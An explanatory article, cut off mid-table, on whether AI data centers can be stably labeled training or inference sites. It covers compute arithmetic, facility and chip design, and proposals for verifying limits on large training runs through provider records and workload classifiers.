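# Whether training versus inference is a stable property of an AI facility

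## What it means to call a data center a training site or an inference site

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, that houses specialized AI chips and their power supply, cooling and networks. Companies use it for two broad kinds of work, training and inference. Training makes a model by processing a very large body of data and adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference runs a model to get output, without changing its weights. Company announcements, market analysts and some proposals for regulating AI classify data centers as training sites or inference sites. Whether that label is a plain fact about a place, as "oil refinery" is, depends on what the speaker means by it, how much of the site it covers, and for how long.

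### From the chip to the fleet

The smallest relevant unit is the accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Several accelerators usually share one computer, called a node. Fast links join nodes into a cluster, a set of accelerators networked closely enough to work on one job. A campus is one location with one or more data-center buildings, and it may hold several clusters. An operator's fleet is all the accelerators it owns or rents, across all locations.

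People use "data center" more loosely than these definitions. The term can mean a single computing cluster or a group of nearby buildings that may not be networked together. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), an account of the company's Fairwater sites, describes each Fairwater data center as a single coherent cluster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the largest sites using satellite images and permits, counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other (roughly within 10 km) and share a hardware owner or facility operator, whether or not a network joins them. By that count, the site with the most computing power is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips.

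### The stages of a model's life

Most developers publish little about how they make a model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually full account of six open models. The largest model went through the following stages.

Pretraining came first and took most of the compute. The model learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. A shorter stage, which the developers call mid-training, continued this on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data with much longer documents. Reinforcement learning followed, in which a model attempts a task several times, a checker scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. The team trained five specialist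 versions this way and merged them into one model. Fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of demonstrations, corrected the remaining weaknesses. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning together took 13.3 days. After that, a model is ready for serving, which is inference done for users or customers.

Anthropic (2026) outlines the same order for its Claude models, with pretraining on large datasets followed by "substantial post-training". *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how companies that rent out computing could help enforce AI rules, adds a design stage before pretraining, in which researchers try out architectures and datasets on a smaller scale.

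Developing a model involves inference well before the model is served to users. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts, called rollouts, and generating them changes no weights. The K2-Horizon team also made about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining, and Anthropic lists data generated by other models among its training material. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* counts evaluation and synthetic data generation as parts of "AI training", along with pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Evaluating a model and generating text with it are both inference in the technical sense. An operator could therefore honestly call a hall a training hall while no machine in it was updating weights.

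### What one token costs

Training and inference differ technically in the passes a token makes through the model. Inference uses only forward passes, in which the token enters as a list of numbers and each layer multiplies that list by its weights and adds up the products. Each weight is used in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with $N$ parameters (here, the weights) needs about $2N$ operations to process one token in a forward pass.

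Training adds a backward pass. The software compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, measures the error, and works back through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would alter that error. This takes two calculations at every layer. One finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the layer before it needs in order to continue the chain. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's own weights, which is the information the update uses. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite imagery, writes out the count for a single layer, and each of the two calculations costs as much as the forward pass:

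$$\text{running: } 2N \qquad\qquad \text{training: } 2N + 2N + 2N = 6N$$

The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights on any one token, so $N$ has to be the number of active parameters for these models. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 376 billion parameters outside its vocabulary tables, of which about 23.6 billion are active. Its pretraining therefore took roughly $6 \times 23.6 \times 10^{9} \times 15.1 \times 10^{12}$, or $2.1 \times 10^{24}$, operations. Running it takes about 47 billion operations per token, so it would have to process about 45 trillion tokens in service to use as much arithmetic as pretraining did.

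The rule is an approximation. Kaplan and colleagues dropped a term that grows with the length of text the model has in view, because it was small for the models they studied, but it isn't always small now. With the dimensions the K2-Horizon team reports, Kaplan's formula puts the missing term at about an eighth of $2N$ for the 8,000-token passages of pretraining and about eight times $2N$ for the 512,000-token passages late in mid-training. The backward pass grows in proportion, so training still takes three times as much computation as running the model.

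That ratio is of limited help in telling training sites from inference sites. A third of the arithmetic in pretraining is the forward pass, which uses the same kind of multiplication as serving. Generating a rollout token takes $2N$ operations, the same as generating a token for a paying customer. *sGPO* (2026), a paper on more efficient reinforcement learning, counts rollout tokens this way.

### Three readings of the label

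Calling a campus a training site may describe its design, meaning that its builders chose the location, cooling and network with training in mind. Iron Mountain's *AI training vs. AI inference data centers* (2026), an explainer from a company that runs data centers, uses the terms this way and lists differences between the two kinds of facility in power density, cooling, location and cost. What a site was originally designed for can't change later, but it can include more than one use. Microsoft presents Fairwater as well suited to training the next frontier models and also as built "with fungibility in mind", so that the company can move different workloads around its wider system.

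The speaker may instead mean the site's current use, which is the jobs its accelerators are running. Only the operator, and perhaps its customer, sees these jobs directly. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that even a perfect analysis of a site can leave it unclear who uses the site and how much of it they use.

The speaker may also mean capability, or what the hardware could run if the operator chose. Capability depends on the chips, their memory, the network and the power supply, and it changes when someone installs new equipment. Epoch AI's published figures for power, chip numbers and peak operations per second mostly measure capability, though they lean slightly toward training. The group rates chips at their speed in an 8-bit number format because most frontier training runs use that format, and it notes that inference is more likely to use a 4-bit one.

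All three readings require choosing a unit, such as a hall, a building or a campus. According to SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, the Iowa campus where GPT-3.5 was trained was Microsoft's first major training cluster for OpenAI, but OpenAI probably used only two data halls in one building there, about 19 megawatts. "Training site" is accurate for those two halls but doesn't describe the rest of the campus. McKinsey's *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies* reports that about 70 percent of new core cloud campuses combine inference with general computing, often in separate buildings or halls. A single campus can also be too small a unit. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said in the company's account of its linked Fairwater sites that training a model now takes several data centers. Such a job uses part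 of the company's fleet, and each campus does only some of the training.

The labels "training site" and "inference site" also need a stated time period, at least when they describe use or capability. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tried to recognize training from five-second electrical recordings, whereas a limit on the size of a training run applies to a total that builds up over weeks or months. On timescales between these, a cluster's use can vary. Heim and colleagues give the example of one set of nodes that could spend the same period on a single large training run, several small ones, or serving. To label a site for a whole year, someone must decide whether the label depends on what took up most of the hours, what took up most of the arithmetic, or whether any large training run took place.

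### An invented campus

Suppose an operator announces a "training campus" with two halls of 20,000 identical accelerators. Hall A has a fast network throughout and pretrains a new model day and night. Hall B has a lower-bandwidth network, which its planners thought sufficient for serving. It answers customers' requests from six in the morning until ten at night. For the other eight hours, it generates rollouts for a second model and sends them to a campus in another state, where other accelerators update that model's weights.

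| Unit | Designed for | Running at noon | Running at 2 a.m. | Could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall A | Training | Training | Training | Either |
| Hall B | Inference | Inference, for customers | Inference, for training | Either, with large training jobs slower |
| Campus | Training, by its announcement | Half training, half serving | Half training, half inference for training | Either |
| Fleet | Both | Both | Both | Either |

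Only the 2 a.m. column is hard to classify. No weights change in Hall B at that hour, so by the technical definition the hall is doing inference. But no customer is waiting for the output, and the whole campus is being used to make models.

Even when people agree on what the campus did over a day, the share they call training depends on whether they count rollouts and whether they measure accelerator-hours or operations. Hall A accounts for half of the accelerator-hours, so the campus is 50 percent training by that measure, or 67 percent if rollouts count as training. If Hall A achieves 40 percent of its chips' peak rate and Hall B achieves 10 percent, the training share of operations is 80 percent without rollouts and 87 percent with them.

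Classifying a hall by what it could do gives yet another answer. Hall B was designed for inference and runs it around the clock. But if each accelerator peaks at $10^{15}$ operations per second, and if the thinner network held the hall to 20 percent of peak on a training job, it could still repeat the pretraining of the largest K2-Horizon model in about six days, which is short enough to fall between two monthly inspections.

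### Why outsiders want the label, and three views of it

Outsiders mostly want the label either to check limits on training or to estimate how far along a developer is. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early scheme for verifying rules on large training runs by monitoring the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ operations but let people keep using existing models, so its monitoring begins by determining whether a set of chips is doing training or inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) observes that many such proposals assume someone can tell the two apart. For estimating a developer's progress, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) set its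 figures for individual sites beside a projection that the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. That comparison is more informative if one knows how much of a site will go to training. Both purposes assume that models get their abilities from training. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats that assumption as partly outdated, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules as models gain more from computing done while they run.

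There are three main views of how far the label can be relied on, and each interprets it differently. The first is that companies build each site for one use and that use doesn't change, so an outsider can establish the design once and rely on it for years. The second is that the label can apply to jobs but not to sites. Heim and colleagues, whose work supports this view, think a cloud provider could probably recognize large pretraining and inference workloads from data it already collects, although *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still lists workload classification among the unsolved problems. The third is that rules should count capacity and ignore use. Another point from Heim and colleagues can support this view, namely that the total computing a customer has used is an upper limit on the computing used by any single job, whatever the job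 was.

The view that sites keep their use would be wrong if operators often reassigned clusters. Classifying jobs fails if an operator can easily disguise training, or if an inspector can't tell training rollouts from customer traffic. A count of capacity is hard to distort in that way, but capacity alone isn't enough information to enforce a rule that forbids large training runs and permits large-scale serving.

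## The view that sites are built for one use and keep it

One reason to treat "training site" as a lasting description is that a company building for training can leave out much of what a conventional data center contains, and adding it later is expensive. *Building AI data centres at half the cost* (Loizeau, 2026), an analysis from the consultancy Analysys Mason, reports that neoclouds (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) spend roughly half as much capital per megawatt as builders of conventional cloud facilities. They pack chips densely, which shrinks the building, and let the cooling liquid run at around 40°C, so that dry outdoor coolers can replace most of the chillers. They also buy less backup power and build where electricity is cheap. All of these savings depend on the site being used for large-scale training, or for inference that can tolerate an outage. Loizeau expects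 that if time-critical inference grows, parts of these sites will need retrofits.

An owner in that position has a good reason to keep the original use, and an outsider who knew the design could predict the use for years without seeing any of the jobs run there. The reliability of that prediction depends on the cost of changing each design feature, which varies widely.

### What differs, and what it costs to change

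Training and serving sites differ most clearly in their networks. A pretraining run splits one job across all the chips, and at each step the chips must combine their calculated weight changes before any of them can continue. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta therefore connects its chips through what Microsoft describes as a single flat network, able to join hundreds of thousands of them, and the building has two stories to keep the cables short. In *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, Nadella, the company's chief executive, says the building has about five million network connections. Serving demands less of the network at this scale, because separate copies of a model can answer separate requests without communicating.

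Networking is a modest part of the budget for a new site. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports estimates by the brokerage Bernstein of about 3 percent for switches and 2 to 3 percent each for network cards, data-processing cards and copper cabling, or roughly a tenth altogether. Adding such a network to working buildings is much harder. Meta (2025), in a history of its infrastructure, describes emptying five production data centers to make one cluster of 129,000 H100 chips. The company had to move thousands of racks and, according to the storage vendor VAST Data, rebuild entire networks to connect the buildings. *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports that Yee Jiun Song, a Meta vice president of engineering, called taking down live data centers "extremely expensive". Still, the job took only months and turned five buildings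 that had been running Meta's live services into one of the largest AI clusters of its time, so even the cost of networking didn't fix their use permanently.

Large training runs also favor uniform hardware. One slow chip holds up all the others, and one failed chip can stop the job, whereas if a server fails to answer a web request, another machine can handle it. Meta now installs five or six kinds of hardware a year and finds that the variety makes jobs hard to move and leaves machines underused. Making a mixed site uniform means replacing its chips, which are its most expensive part, but operators replace them every few years anyway. In Epoch AI's cost model for a one-gigawatt site, each dollar spent on servers and networks adds about 24 cents to annual costs, compared with 13 cents for each dollar spent on the facility, largely because servers have shorter lives. An owner who waits for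 the normal replacement date can make a hall uniform at little extra cost.

Power density looks like a more permanent difference. Loizeau puts a conventional rack at 5 to 20 kilowatts and a current top-end Nvidia rack at up to 142. Air cooling becomes impractical at around 40 kilowatts per rack, according to STL Partners' *Liquid cooling retrofits can cost roughly 80% less*. STL Partners estimates that a liquid-cooling retrofit costs about $2 million per megawatt, against at least $11 million for new liquid-cooled capacity. Airedale, which makes cooling equipment, supported that work. STL Partners' *The hidden economics of liquid-cooled data centre retrofits* adds costs that the $2 million figure omits, such as lost rent and the risk of downtime. In its model of a 60-megawatt site, a retrofit breaks even if the new space rents for about 15 percent more than the old with a tenant already signed,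 or about 28 percent more without one. Epoch AI estimates in its model that liquid cooling adds 7 to 10 percent to the construction cost of a new building. On these figures, adding liquid cooling later costs two or three times as much as including it from the start.

Meta used a cheaper workaround in its older halls, which had no facility liquid cooling. It put four cooling racks beside every two racks of Nvidia chips, which tripled the floor space. High density also comes from the newest chips, whatever job they run. Google, for example, cools both its training chip and its inference chip with liquid. An outsider who sees dense, liquid-cooled racks can therefore infer roughly how new the hardware is, but not whether it is used for training or inference.

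Training tolerates power failures better than inference does, which can affect how much backup power a site needs. A training job periodically saves its state in a checkpoint and can resume from the last one after a power failure. Loizeau puts the loss at seconds or minutes of computing in many cases. A customer whose request is interrupted can't resume as easily. Microsoft chose the Atlanta site for its reliable grid supply and left out on-site generation, battery-backed power supplies and duplicate power feeds for the chips. It aims for 99.99 percent availability there, or less than an hour of outage a year, for what 99.9 percent usually costs.

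Adding full backup later would be expensive but possible. Bernstein attributes 6 percent of a data center's cost to generators and turbines and 4 percent to battery-backed supplies, which together come to about $3 billion per gigawatt. Backup alone may cost less, since some sites use turbines as their main supply. The owner may not need full backup, though. Meta has long had software that moves user traffic away from a data center that is having problems, and any operator with spare capacity at other sites can do the same. A site without generators is therefore acceptable for hosting one of several copies of a service, though it would be a poor place for the only copy.

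Location is the one feature of a site that a retrofit can't change. Training tolerates delay, so developers can build training sites on remote land near cheap power, while a service that must respond instantly benefits from being near its users. Location can also limit which customers a site may legally serve. Nadella gave the example of a Texas site that can't serve some European customers, even if they would accept slower responses, because of rules on where their data may go.

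### Chips made for one use

Specialized chips might seem to confirm this view, since a building full of inference chips ought to be an inference site. Google announced separate chips for training and inference in April 2026. Vahdat explains in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that the company had foreseen rising demand for inference several years earlier and decided that specialized chips would be more efficient. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), both Google staff, give the specifications in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*.

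| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Main use, according to Google | Large-scale pretraining | Sampling, serving and reasoning |
| Peak rate, 4-bit operations per second | 12.6 × 10¹⁵ | 10.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Main memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Speed of main memory | 6,528 GB per second | 8,601 GB per second |
| Memory on the chip itself | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Largest pod of directly linked chips | 9,600 | 1,024 active |

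The chips themselves differ mainly in their balance between arithmetic and memory speed. A model writes an answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the weights from memory and do only about two operations with each. Serving many customers at once lets the chip do more arithmetic per fetch, but memory often remains the bottleneck. In training, thousands of tokens pass through the model together, so each fetch supports far more arithmetic. The ratio of peak arithmetic rate to memory speed is about 1,930 operations per byte for TPU 8t and 1,170 for TPU 8i.

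These are differences of degree. The inference chip has 80 percent of the training chip's peak rate, and Vahdat notes that "both chips can run various workloads". Gupta and Mugazambi describe TPU 8i as optimized for both post-training and serving, and Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, lists it under "inference and reinforcement learning". A later chip on the same page, TPU 8tx, is mainly for confidential inference, but Google also recommends it for small-scale training.

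Pod size matters more for a large run. Google's network for TPU 8t can join over 134,000 chips, and its software can spread one training job over more than a million. A TPU 8i pod is much smaller, but in eleven days it could still perform $10^{24}$ operations, the limit that Scher and colleagues proposed for training runs. This assumes that 8-bit arithmetic runs at half the 4-bit rate and that a training job achieves 20 percent of the 8-bit rate, or about $10^{18}$ operations per second.

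Microsoft's Maia 200 is a similar case, but its label is more explicit. Microsoft (2026) announced the chip in January as an inference accelerator, and the title of the company's fuller account, *Maia 200*, calls it "built for inference". In that account, Microsoft says its Superintelligence team "will use" the chip to generate synthetic data and for reinforcement learning, to improve the company's next models. This was a plan, and it doesn't establish how much of this work the chips have since done. Microsoft also didn't specify which part of reinforcement learning it meant. Generating rollouts would suit the chip best, and the weight updates could then happen elsewhere. Either way, a hall of Maia 200s would be designed for inference but used partly to develop models.

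The best example of a lasting inference label comes from chips designed for older buildings. SambaNova, an American chip company, sells a rack called the SN50 for the stage of inference that writes the output. Tom's Hardware's *SambaNova introduces new AI accelerator, partners with Intel to deploy Xeon CPUs* reports that each rack holds 16 chips and draws 20 kilowatts, so it can run in an ordinary air-cooled hall. The company promises in *Size Your AI Deployment* that customers need no liquid-cooling retrofit. In an interview reported in Anthony (2026), *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites*, SambaNova vice president Anton McGonnell said that newer GPU racks can need reinforced floors, and that power and cooling equipment takes 18 to 24 months to arrive. McGonnell is selling the alternative, but the obstacles are real and resemble those Meta faced.

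At most 256 of these chips can work as one closely linked group, which fills 16 racks and draws about 320 kilowatts. SambaNova also offers reference designs of 2 and 10 megawatts, so a site can be much larger than its largest group. A telephone company's old equipment hall filled with such racks won't host a frontier pretraining run next year, because the owner would first have to replace the chips, the network and the cooling, and perhaps the floor.

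### Forecasts of two markets

Much of the popular idea that there are two kinds of facility comes from market forecasts by firms with services to sell. McKinsey, which advises companies and investors on where and what to build, assigns training to large, dense campuses and inference to sites in or near cities in *The future of AI workloads*. It forecasts that power demand will grow from 23.1 gigawatts in 2025 to 62.2 in 2030 for training, and from 20.9 to 93.3 for inference. JLL, which brokers and manages commercial property, predicts that inference will overtake training in 2027, according to W.Media's *Global DC capacity to go up by 100 GW*. This roughly agrees with McKinsey's forecast, in which average growth rates would bring inference level with training during 2026.

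These forecasts divide work between training and inference, but they don't require each building to do only one. A campus that trained a model one month could serve a gigawatt of inference demand the next. JLL's evidence about buildings may not be specific to training either. W.Media quotes the firm's head of data-center research as saying that training facilities need ten times the power density of traditional data centers and rent for 60 percent more. STL Partners also cites JLL for a premium of up to 60 percent, but for "AI-optimised facilities" in general. If both figures come from the same finding, tenants are paying for space that can hold modern AI racks, and they could use it for training or inference.

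McKinsey predicts differences in where companies will build, and those could last. A small site in a city center has little land or spare power for a huge cluster. The forecast gives less reason to think the big campuses will stick to training. If inference demand grows more than fourfold in five years, the owners of those campuses will have a growing incentive to use them for inference.

### Unsuitability runs mostly one way

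A cluster fit for a very large training run usually has everything that serving requires. Its chips can run the model, its memory can hold it, and a network faster than the job needs does no harm. The owner wastes some of the money spent on that network, which is about a tenth of the site's cost by Bernstein's figures. This is a reason to prefer other uses, but not much of an obstacle. During a tour of Microsoft's Atlanta site, Nadella said, "It's not like it's going to be used only for one workload forever." He said Microsoft wanted to gather computing power there for large training jobs, but would later use it for generating data and for inference as well.

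Serving now also needs some of the equipment that once distinguished training sites. The largest models no longer fit on one server, so operators spread a single copy over many. In a mixture-of-experts model, the parts that a token needs may sit on different chips, and any chip may have to send data to any other. Google changed the wiring of TPU 8i for this reason. Google's training chips form a three-dimensional grid that wraps around at the edges, which suits communication between neighbors. In a grid of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, a message between the two most distant chips makes $4 + 4 + 8 = 16$ hops. The TPU 8i layout cuts this to seven for the same 1,024 chips. Microsoft designed Maia 200 to work in clusters of up to 6,144 chips. These groups are far smaller than a frontier training cluster, but a tightly linked network is no longer enough to show that the owner built a hall for training.

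A remote training campus may be wrong for some customers but suitable for a large share of the rest. Data-residency laws can exclude whole groups of customers. Distance adds little delay, because a signal needs only about 20 milliseconds to cross 2,000 kilometers of optical fiber and return. That delay matters for a voice conversation, but as Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis pointed out in the same interview, it hardly matters when a model reasons for 30 seconds or an agent works for hours. Nadella agreed, and said location still matters because of data-residency laws and the need to be close to stored data.

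Switching a site from inference to training is much harder than the reverse, but only for large single runs. A site with many small groups of chips can still fine-tune models, train small ones or generate rollouts. SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence* argues that reinforcement learning lets data centers scattered around the United States help improve one model. An inference site that can't host a frontier pretraining run may therefore still help produce a frontier model.

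Owners also have reasons to avoid committing a building to one use. Nadella said Microsoft stopped work on some sites partly because the next generations of Nvidia chips would need very different power and cooling, and the company didn't want gigawatts of buildings fit for only one generation. *Agile AI architectures*, by Ranganathan and Vahdat, describes Google's similar aim of building data centers from standard, interchangeable parts and choosing their final equipment as late as possible. Both companies sell cloud computing and profit from appearing flexible, so their statements are weak evidence of how often they switch uses, but better evidence that they are spending money to be able to. Loizeau, who makes the best case for specialized design, calls it a short-term bet on training and notes that conventional data centers can last well beyond 25 years. A building that lasts that long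 will outlive several generations of chips, and each replacement gives the owner a chance to change the building's use.

### The part of the label that lasts

The durable part of the label is the upper limit on a single large run. For a job confined to one site, that limit is

$$C_{\max} = n \times p \times u \times t$$

where $n$ is the largest number of accelerators that the network can join for one job, $p$ is each one's peak rate, $u$ is the utilization the job achieves and $t$ is its length in seconds. New software can raise $u$ somewhat. To raise $n$ or $p$ by much, the owner has to install chips, cables, power or cooling, which takes months even for a company that moves as fast as Meta did. Actual use has no such anchor. An operator with suitable hardware can start serving from a training cluster without moving a single rack.

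The limit differs enormously between sites. *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, from Epoch AI, estimates that the site has computing power equal to 374,000 H100s. At about $2 \times 10^{15}$ 8-bit operations per second for each H100, and the same 20 percent utilization as in the TPU example, the site would reach $10^{24}$ operations in just under two hours. The pod of TPU 8i chips would need eleven days. Both could exceed a threshold set there, so calling one a training site and the other an inference site wouldn't help an inspector enforce it. The difference in speed becomes useful at $10^{27}$ operations, which would take Atlanta about eleven weeks and the pod about thirty years.

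However, an inspector can't always treat one site's limit as the limit on a run. When a job is spread over several linked sites, as Microsoft's Fairwater sites allow, $n$ is the total number of accelerators the operator can usefully connect across them.

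## The view that jobs can be classified but sites cannot

A site's upper limit on a single run rules out some jobs but doesn't reveal which of the remaining jobs the operator is running this week. People who hold the second view accept this and classify jobs instead of sites. A job has a definite start and end, and on rented machines a customer pays for it, so a company that rents out computing has business reasons to record what each job uses. Heim and colleagues make the fullest case that such records can reveal a job's type and size. They focus on the legal entities that own and operate data centers rather than the physical locations, and propose to classify the "workload", meaning one computing task on a particular set of machines.

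Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reach a similar position while asking how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a treaty. They advise governments to track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centers, partly because a training run can be spread over many data centers and partly because chips are closer to the activity a treaty would restrict.

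At the invented campus, this approach would classify the pretraining, the serving and the nightly rollouts separately and leave the campus itself unlabeled.

### What a provider already records

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024, and read the privacy policies of several. They sorted the available data into five kinds.

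| Kind of data | Examples | Do providers hold it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, IP address | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records | Machines requested, hours used | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power use, traffic between nodes | Yes | Partly, probably with a loss of performance |
| Node measurements | Accelerator activity, memory traffic | Some do | Partly, probably with a loss of performance |
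| Contents of the job | Code, data, training settings | No | Not applicable |

The simplest test uses only billing records. A customer who rents tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network is much more likely than other customers to be planning a large training run, and the length of the rental shows whether a run of a given size was possible. These records can justify a closer look, but they are not enough to classify the job, since a company serving a popular model could get the same bill.

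In cluster and node measurements, Heim and colleagues expected frontier training in 2024 to show fairly constant accelerator use, recognizable patterns of data transfer between nodes, and little internet traffic. Serving usually differs in all three respects, because demand rises and falls, copies of the model need little contact with each other, and requests arrive from outside.

The provider can estimate a job's size with the formula for a site's largest run, taking the number of accelerators and the hours from the customer's bill. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days. At about $10^{15}$ 16-bit operations per second for each chip and 34 percent utilization, the total is

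$$10^{4} \times 10^{15} \times 0.34 \times 2.6 \times 10^{6} \approx 9 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. If the provider can read the chips' activity counters, it can replace the assumed utilization with a measured one. Even then, the count may exceed what the training run itself required, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run of $10^{25}$ operations for which the chips actually perform $1.5 \times 10^{25}$. An error of that size matters mainly near a legal threshold.

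### Checking a customer's declaration

A provider can also ask customers what they are doing. Heim and colleagues outline a procedure in which the provider checks the customer's declaration against measurements.

The provider first lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model at a reasonable cost and speed. This list may be short, because providers tend to specialize. For each configuration, the provider collects measurements from jobs whose type it knows, by running or simulating them. Providers with similar hardware could pool these measurements. The provider then uses the measurements to set simple thresholds or train a classifier, and tests the result.

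After that, the provider applies the procedure to any customer who requests or already uses one of the listed configurations. It verifies the customer's identity and asks for a declaration of the intended use. It then runs the classifier on the job to check whether the measurements match the declaration, and investigates further if the result is uncertain.

The declaration makes classification easier because the provider only has to test one stated use, not identify an unknown job. The follow-up matters too, because a mismatch can be innocent. If a customer declares serving but the accelerators run at a constant rate for a month with almost no outside traffic, the customer may be training a model, or may be generating synthetic text in bulk, which is inference.

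Scher and Thiergart discuss a stricter check that builds on Shavit's proposal. The operator keeps a detailed record of a training run, including periodic copies of the weights. A verifier then repeats short segments of the run in a data center that both sides trust and compares the results with the record. This can confirm nearly everything about a run, but it requires the code and data, which providers normally do not see. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the check needs one to five years of development.

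Checks on individual jobs can also support a conclusion about a whole site. If an operator can account for enough of its chip-hours with verified jobs, too few are left over for a prohibited run. An inspector could then conclude, for example, that no large training run took place at the site in March, without classifying the site as a training or inference facility.

### Which signals are useful

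Scher and Thiergart rated individual signals on the assumption that a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the inspectors. "High" means they knew of no major technological obstacle. "Medium" means the method needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably complete in a year. "Low" means the method is a very difficult technical project or politically unworkable. The ratings assume political will comparable to that behind the US response to the September 11 attacks, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of them.

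| Signal | Rating | Time to put in place | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | Low | Under 1 year | Training and inference can both use low precision |
| Number of accelerators in a job | Low | Under 1 year | Job sizes reveal little where one operator controls every job |
| Accelerator utilization | Medium | Under 1 year | Unreliable if the operator wants to mislead |
| Power draw | Medium | Under 1 year | May not follow utilization closely |
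| Changes to weights in memory | Medium | Under 3 years | Method and reliability unclear |
| Match with a recorded baseline | High | Under 2 years | Inspectors need temporary access to code |

Numerical precision is an old way to tell training from inference, and it no longer works well. Developers have trained large models in 8-bit formats since at least 2023, though people sometimes assume that training needs higher precision than inference. Precision is somewhat better for distinguishing AI from other computing.

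Changes to the weights are a more promising signal because they define training, while every other signal in the table is indirect. A method that reliably detected repeated changes to a model's weights would settle most cases, but Scher and Thiergart don't know how to build one. It would also have to read chip memory without exposing the weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

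To record a baseline, inspectors read the code of a permitted job, such as serving a particular model, while measuring the chips' power use and network traffic. Afterwards they only need to check that the measurements stay close to the baseline. They read the code again if the measurements drift or the operator changes its software. The baseline gives inspectors correctly labeled examples from the machines they are monitoring.

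The largest difference that Scher and Thiergart quantify is in communication. Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. In a common form of large-scale training, each group of chips shares corrections for all 405 billion weights at every step. At two bytes per correction and 6.2 seconds per step, that is about 131 gigabytes per second. A group of 128 chips serving the same model would take in about 40,000 tokens per second, or 85 kilobytes per second. The training rate is about 1.5 million times higher.

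Scher and Thiergart would use this difference to restrict chips as well as to classify jobs. Chips would be wired in groups, with fast links within each group and only slow links between groups. Inspectors could verify the wiring with visits and cameras. Text serving could continue, but most large training runs would become impractically slow. Serving images and video needs more bandwidth, however, and training methods that communicate less would weaken the restriction. A hall wired this way would be close to a lasting inference site, because the operator would have to rewire it before using it for a large run.

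### Accuracy in tests

The early evidence came from jobs on university and research computers. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers trained on a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from MIT's Supercloud system, which reached 95 percent accuracy at distinguishing AI jobs across ten model architectures. Distinguishing AI jobs isn't quite the same task as separating training from serving. They also give three reasons such results might not carry over to commercial data centers. Researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and data than real customers use. They tested few hardware configurations and scales. And even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

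In 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* reported 98.2 percent accuracy at identifying training from readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97 percent accuracy with a probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. Their classifier sorted the probe's recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, and they tested it on models that were not in its training data.

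Gargiulo and Kulp explain that training is recognizable by a brief drop in power draw when the chip updates the weights, after the forward and backward passes. Memory speed probably limits this stage, so the arithmetic units do less. Inference has no such stage. Each of their five-second training recordings contained at least one complete update. A single step of a frontier run can take longer than five seconds, as it did for Llama 3.1, so inspectors of such a run would need longer recordings.

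These results answer only some of the earlier doubts. The telemetry study covered nine chip models from four generations, a wider variety than before. But the researchers still ran all the jobs themselves, on at most eight chips at a time, and didn't test serving many users at once, which is the main work of an inference hall. Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip and models of up to 21 billion parameters. Both studies found that deliberate disguise makes detection less reliable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates workload classification as deployable now where customers cooperate, but says it still needs engineering work where they don't.

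### How often a training flag is right

Accuracy alone doesn't tell an inspector how far to trust a flag. That also depends on how common training is among the periods observed. If $p$ is the share of periods that are really training, $s$ is the share of training periods that the classifier flags (its sensitivity), and $c$ is the share of other periods that it correctly leaves unflagged (its specificity), then

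$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

Take a classifier with 98 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity, and apply it to 10,000 periods.

| | 10% of periods are training | 1% of periods are training |
|---|---|---|
| Training periods | 1,000 | 100 |
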